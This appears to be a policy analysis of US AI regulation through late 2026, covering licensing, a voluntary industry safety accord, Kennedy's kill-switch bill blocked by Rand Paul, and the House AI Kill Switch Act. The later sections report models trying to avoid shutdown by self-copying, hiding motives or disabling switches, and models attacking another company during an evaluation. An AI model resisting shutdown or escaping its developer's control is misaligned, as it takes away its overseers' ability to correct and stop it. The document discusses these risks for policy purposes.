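This is a little odd, given how he defended licensing to Hirono. Systems much more powerful than GPT-4 now exist, so his argument should favor a license more strongly today than it did then. He may have decided that waiting for approvals would slow the United States too much in its competition with China, a danger he had already raised with Welch. A less charitable explanation is that licensing was easy to support while none of OpenAI's models would have needed a license.

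### Licenses, tests and audits in December 2026

No federal law requires a license to build or release an AI model, and Congress does not seem close to passing one. In mid-September 2026, it had three AI measures to consider, including one from Kennedy, but had not scheduled a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The administration is not pushing for licenses either. Two weeks later, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

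The tests Altman proposed now exist in a weaker form. The June 2026 order does not force developers to do anything. The government can test a model before release if the developer agrees, and the developer can release the model even if it does not pass. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

Of the proposals, audits have come furthest. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

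The White House announced the first deadlines in a statement on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company promised to set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies must have minimum standards for their internal controls in place and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Altman described a similar danger to Kennedy, a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers.

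Unlike his proposal, the accord has no government agency to enforce safety thresholds, and each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who depends on a client for fees has some reason to be lenient, which is why governments regulate the accountants who audit public companies.

Some states are starting to deal with this. Illinois's approach, which OpenAI has endorsed, includes mandatory third-party audits of AI developers, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. In September OpenAI also backed four California bills, including AB 1405, which would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Stanciuc reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two of the four.

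The federal accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law. The White House has been considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In October, Altman called the accord "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*).

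## What has Kennedy said and done about AI regulation since?

In the seven months after the hearing, Kennedy put his name to two AI bills, neither of which would have created a license or a new agency.

### Labels and financial markets

Kennedy, a Republican, joined Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, in introducing the AI Labeling Act in 2023. It would have required developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) to clearly label the output as AI-generated and to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot. Developers would also have had to take reasonable steps to stop others from publishing unlabeled output on a large scale. A working group would have written voluntary standards to help social media platforms identify AI-generated content.

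Montgomery had testified in favor of something like the chatbot notice. A labeling requirement is also about the easiest AI rule to explain in plain English. Labels probably prevent less fraud than their supporters would like, since a swindler can crop a label out or use a system that never adds one.

In December 2023 Kennedy joined Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, in sponsoring the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. The bill would have had the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the country's main financial regulators, coordinate their response to AI threats to the markets. These threats included deepfakes (fabricated recordings of real people) and trading algorithms that all react the same way and turn a dip into a mass sell-off. The council would also have looked for gaps in existing rules. The bill would have tripled penalties for using AI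 to manipulate a market or commit securities fraud, and made firms that used an AI model liable under securities law for whatever the model did.

The second bill is close to what Montgomery recommended, with existing regulators policing AI in their own fields. Congress passed neither.

### The vote on state AI laws

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The House had approved a version that overrode such laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote a Senate version. It would have required states that took funds from a $42.5 billion broadband program to pause enforcement of their AI rules, according to Privacy Daily (2025). The affected laws included ones on sexually explicit and political deepfakes, according to Duffy's *US Senate Votes To Strike Controversial AI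 Regulation Moratorium*.

*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reported that Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, so Kennedy was one of the 99 senators who voted against it.

Cruz also voted to remove the provision, which was his own. The weekend before, he had tried to save it through a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, adding language to protect child safety laws and a Tennessee law against AI copies of an artist's voice. Blackburn backed out. Cruz said the deal could have "passed easily" if she hadn't, according to PBS, and then supported her amendment, conceding that many of his colleagues would rather not vote on the matter.

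If Cruz was right, many of the 99 would have accepted some kind of moratorium that same week. Kennedy may or may not have been among them. His vote shows little more than that he was unwilling to defend the moratorium once it had lost.

It is also weak evidence of his views on federal rules, because a senator can want states to be free to regulate AI and still oppose federal regulation. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, for example, opposed the moratorium in June 2025 and blocked Kennedy's most ambitious AI bill fifteen months later.

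### The AI Emergency Button Act

By September 2026 AI had become much harder for senators to avoid. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a researcher resigning from Anthropic had warned that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Three years earlier, Kennedy had asked his witnesses to assume something similar for the sake of argument. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry must slow down. Altman agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support. Stanciuc reported that Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press he had never had an industry or a chief executive ask for regulation.

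Four days after Amodei's statement, on Wednesday 16 September, Kennedy took the AI Emergency Button Act to the Senate floor. He said that if a company wanted to sell an advanced AI model in the United States, "it has got to have a kill switch", according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Hill. A kill switch lets people shut down an AI system in an emergency. The company, not the federal government, would operate the switch.

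Kennedy based his case on the risk of losing control of AI. He pointed to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then does the same. Each round could go faster than the last and leave people less time to check the result. He warned that in the worst case a model could operate beyond effective human control. He said he wanted to "strike a balance between innovation and public safety".

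As Kennedy described it, the bill would only require a company to be able to turn its product off. Nobody would need permission to build or release anything, and no official would judge whether a model was safe.

That is roughly true for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Shutting a model down is harder when it runs in several other companies' data centers, or when it works as an agent, carrying out long tasks on its own with access to other people's computers. In those cases, somebody has to plan and rehearse the shutdown in advance. A legal duty to do so could be useful, because such planning is easy to put off.

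Kennedy's summary doesn't explain which models count as "advanced". Anadolu Agency's English account of the debate mentions no size threshold and no penalty for selling a model without a switch. The agency's Turkish report, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, describes the duty as covering companies' superintelligent models. A bill about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might apply to few or no products on sale in 2026, while one about "advanced" AI could apply to many.

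Kennedy's remedy also doesn't match his worry. If AI systems start improving themselves quickly, they will most likely do it inside the companies that build them, before they go on the market. A rule that applies when a company sells a model would therefore help only if developers built the switch early and kept it working throughout development.

### How one senator could stop it

Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a procedure the Senate uses for much of its uncontroversial business. A senator asks the chamber to take up a bill and pass it immediately. If nobody objects when the presiding officer asks, the bill passes without a recorded vote, which saves days of debate. A single objection stops it, even if every other senator supports the bill.

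Paul objected.

Sen. Rand Paul has used this veto before, including on members of his own party. In December 2023 he blocked a bill requiring carmakers to include AM radio in electric vehicles. He told the Senate there was "a certain amount of irony" in Republicans proposing mandates on business, according to The Desk's *Sen. Rand Paul prevents “unanimous” passage of AM radio bill* (2023). In April 2026 a colleague complained that 99 senators supported a bill nicknamed "Spy Fridge" and only Paul opposed it, according to the floor record on congress.wiki (2026). The colleague offered to stop blocking Paul's bill about a Boys & Girls Club in Paducah, Kentucky, if Paul would let the "Spy Fridge" bill through.

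Kennedy's bill was another mandate on business, so he can hardly have been surprised. Stanciuc had reported the day before that Kennedy planned to introduce it that Wednesday, so he was asking the Senate to pass it without a committee hearing or a chance for amendments. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) called the attempt a long shot. Kennedy told the network there was "no appetite in my caucus" for doing anything about AI. He may have hoped to embarrass his colleagues into acting, or at least to make one of them object publicly.

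The headline *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) slightly overstates what happened. Paul's objection defeated the request, but a committee could still take up the bill, or the majority leader could bring it to the floor in the ordinary way, which usually takes 60 votes to end debate. Because there was no roll call, nobody knows how the other 98 senators would have voted. Kennedy's remark about his caucus suggests that Paul was far from alone among Republicans, but one senator's impression is weak evidence.

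### Paul's objection and his offer

Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and that acting too quickly could kill innovation. He objected specifically that the mandate was open-ended. He said AI would soon be everywhere in the economy and the bill could reach search engines and medical applications, and asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?"

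If the bill works as Kennedy described it, the duty would fall on the company that sells the model, so it probably wouldn't apply to a doctor who only uses prescription software. The software's maker might be covered, depending on whether a product built on another company's model counts as an advanced AI model. Paul was right that a law should settle this before it passes.

His example also points to a problem he didn't quite raise, which is that many products can run on the same underlying model. If the developer shuts that model off, the prescription checker stops working along with the rogue agent that caused the alarm. Hospitals would need a backup, and the developer would have to weigh the harm of leaving the model on against the harm of turning it off, possibly within minutes. This is a stronger reason for careful drafting, and perhaps for a switch that can shut off some uses and leave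 others running, than for having no switch at all.

Paul proposed replacing the bill with a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, arguing that another congressional study could cause more delay.

He had some grounds for impatience. His own subcommittee had begun its hearings on AI more than three years earlier, in 2023. That same year, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had brought lawmakers and technology executives together to outline a plan for AI. Fox News noted that Congress had passed no guardrails on AI development since then.

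Paul responded the next day, telling reporters that regulating something so pervasive would require hearing from people in the industry and debating how the rules should work. He said it would be crazy to "get on the floor one day and regulate an ...". Paul had the stronger argument, at least on procedure, because even three years of general hearings on AI can't replace a hearing on what this bill means by "advanced". Still, Kennedy could have accepted committee review and kept pushing the bill, and Paul could have offered an amendment that exempted search engines and medical software. Neither seems to have tried very hard to reach a deal.

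### The House version

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had already introduced a more detailed bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), on 23 July 2026. According to Semafor, OpenAI had disclosed that week that its models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Like Kennedy's bill, theirs would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, but unlike his, it would let the government order a shutdown. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could require a company to take emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’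 under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Lieu as saying the law is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm".

The House bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model, with a further test based on the computing power used to train it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, which would add up to $500 million in 25 days.

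The revenue test addresses much of Paul's complaint, since very few makers of medical software earn $500 million from an AI model. But the test could miss even a very capable model if its developer gives it away and earns almost nothing from it. A kill switch, like a recall or a revoked license, is also hard to enforce on downloaded copies.

Under the House bill, Homeland Security could also order a company to slow a model down or suspend it instead of shutting it off. Officials and companies might act sooner if they could try something less drastic first. The bill would also require companies to report serious incidents and submit systems for testing before deployment, according to 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that urges people to lobby for the bill. The testing requirement makes the House bill much closer to what Altman proposed in 2023 than Kennedy's bill is.

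Accounts of the House bill differ on when the government could step in. Tom's Hardware says it could do so when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, while the text on Lieu's site refers to systems that could cause such harm. The wording on Lieu's site would let officials act on a prediction instead of waiting for a catastrophe, which makes the power more useful but also easier to abuse.

Kennedy's choice to leave the switch with the companies avoids that second danger. A company also sees trouble in its own systems before any official does and can respond faster. But it loses money every hour its model is off, and its executives may persuade themselves that they can fix the problem without a shutdown. Kennedy's description of his bill doesn't mention anyone who could overrule them.

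### Would a kill switch work?

Both bills assume that the switch will work. Semafor pointed out that a capable model may take steps to prevent people from turning it off, such as copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. It reported that models have already been caught trying all three. Altman raised the first of these dangers with Kennedy in 2023.

A kill switch works most reliably against ordinary failures, such as an agent stuck in a destructive loop, and least reliably against the runaway system Kennedy spoke of on the Senate floor. Testing models before release for the ability to copy themselves to outside machines would make the switch more reliable, but Kennedy did not mention testing when he presented his bill.

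The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) went further and argued that requiring the switch would itself be dangerous. The concern has some merit, because a switch that can turn off a system used by hospitals, banks and power companies would attract hackers, and the more completely it works, the more damage they could do. But developers who can stop their own servers already have this problem, and the law could require them to guard the switch.

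Supporters of the House bill argued that shutdown controls would help the industry. In a statement released by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network compared them to the brakes that let a car go fast. He predicted that developers who could monitor and stop their agents would release products faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. If he is right, many companies will build good shutdown controls without a law, and the law will mainly affect careless companies.

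### Competition in the Senate

Kennedy's bill also faced competing proposals. Josh Hawley had introduced a bipartisan bill covering national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wanted to ban superintelligence. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing other things Congress had not finished, including a budget.

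Gold's sources thought the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 was one that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was drafting with Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Thune decides which bills reach the Senate floor, and he had little reason to spend time on Kennedy's while working on his own.

Senate negotiators were also discussing a text, possibly the same one, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A power to block models goes well beyond a kill switch and is fairly close to the licensing that Altman once proposed to Kennedy. The override would reopen the July 2025 debate over limiting state AI laws, this time with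 federal rules offered in exchange. Kennedy's vote against the moratorium does not show whether he would accept that exchange.

Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it. Kennedy will then be in the minority because Democrats won the Senate in the November 2026 elections, but senators in the minority can also ask for unanimous consent. Paul, whose term runs until 2029, will still be able to object.
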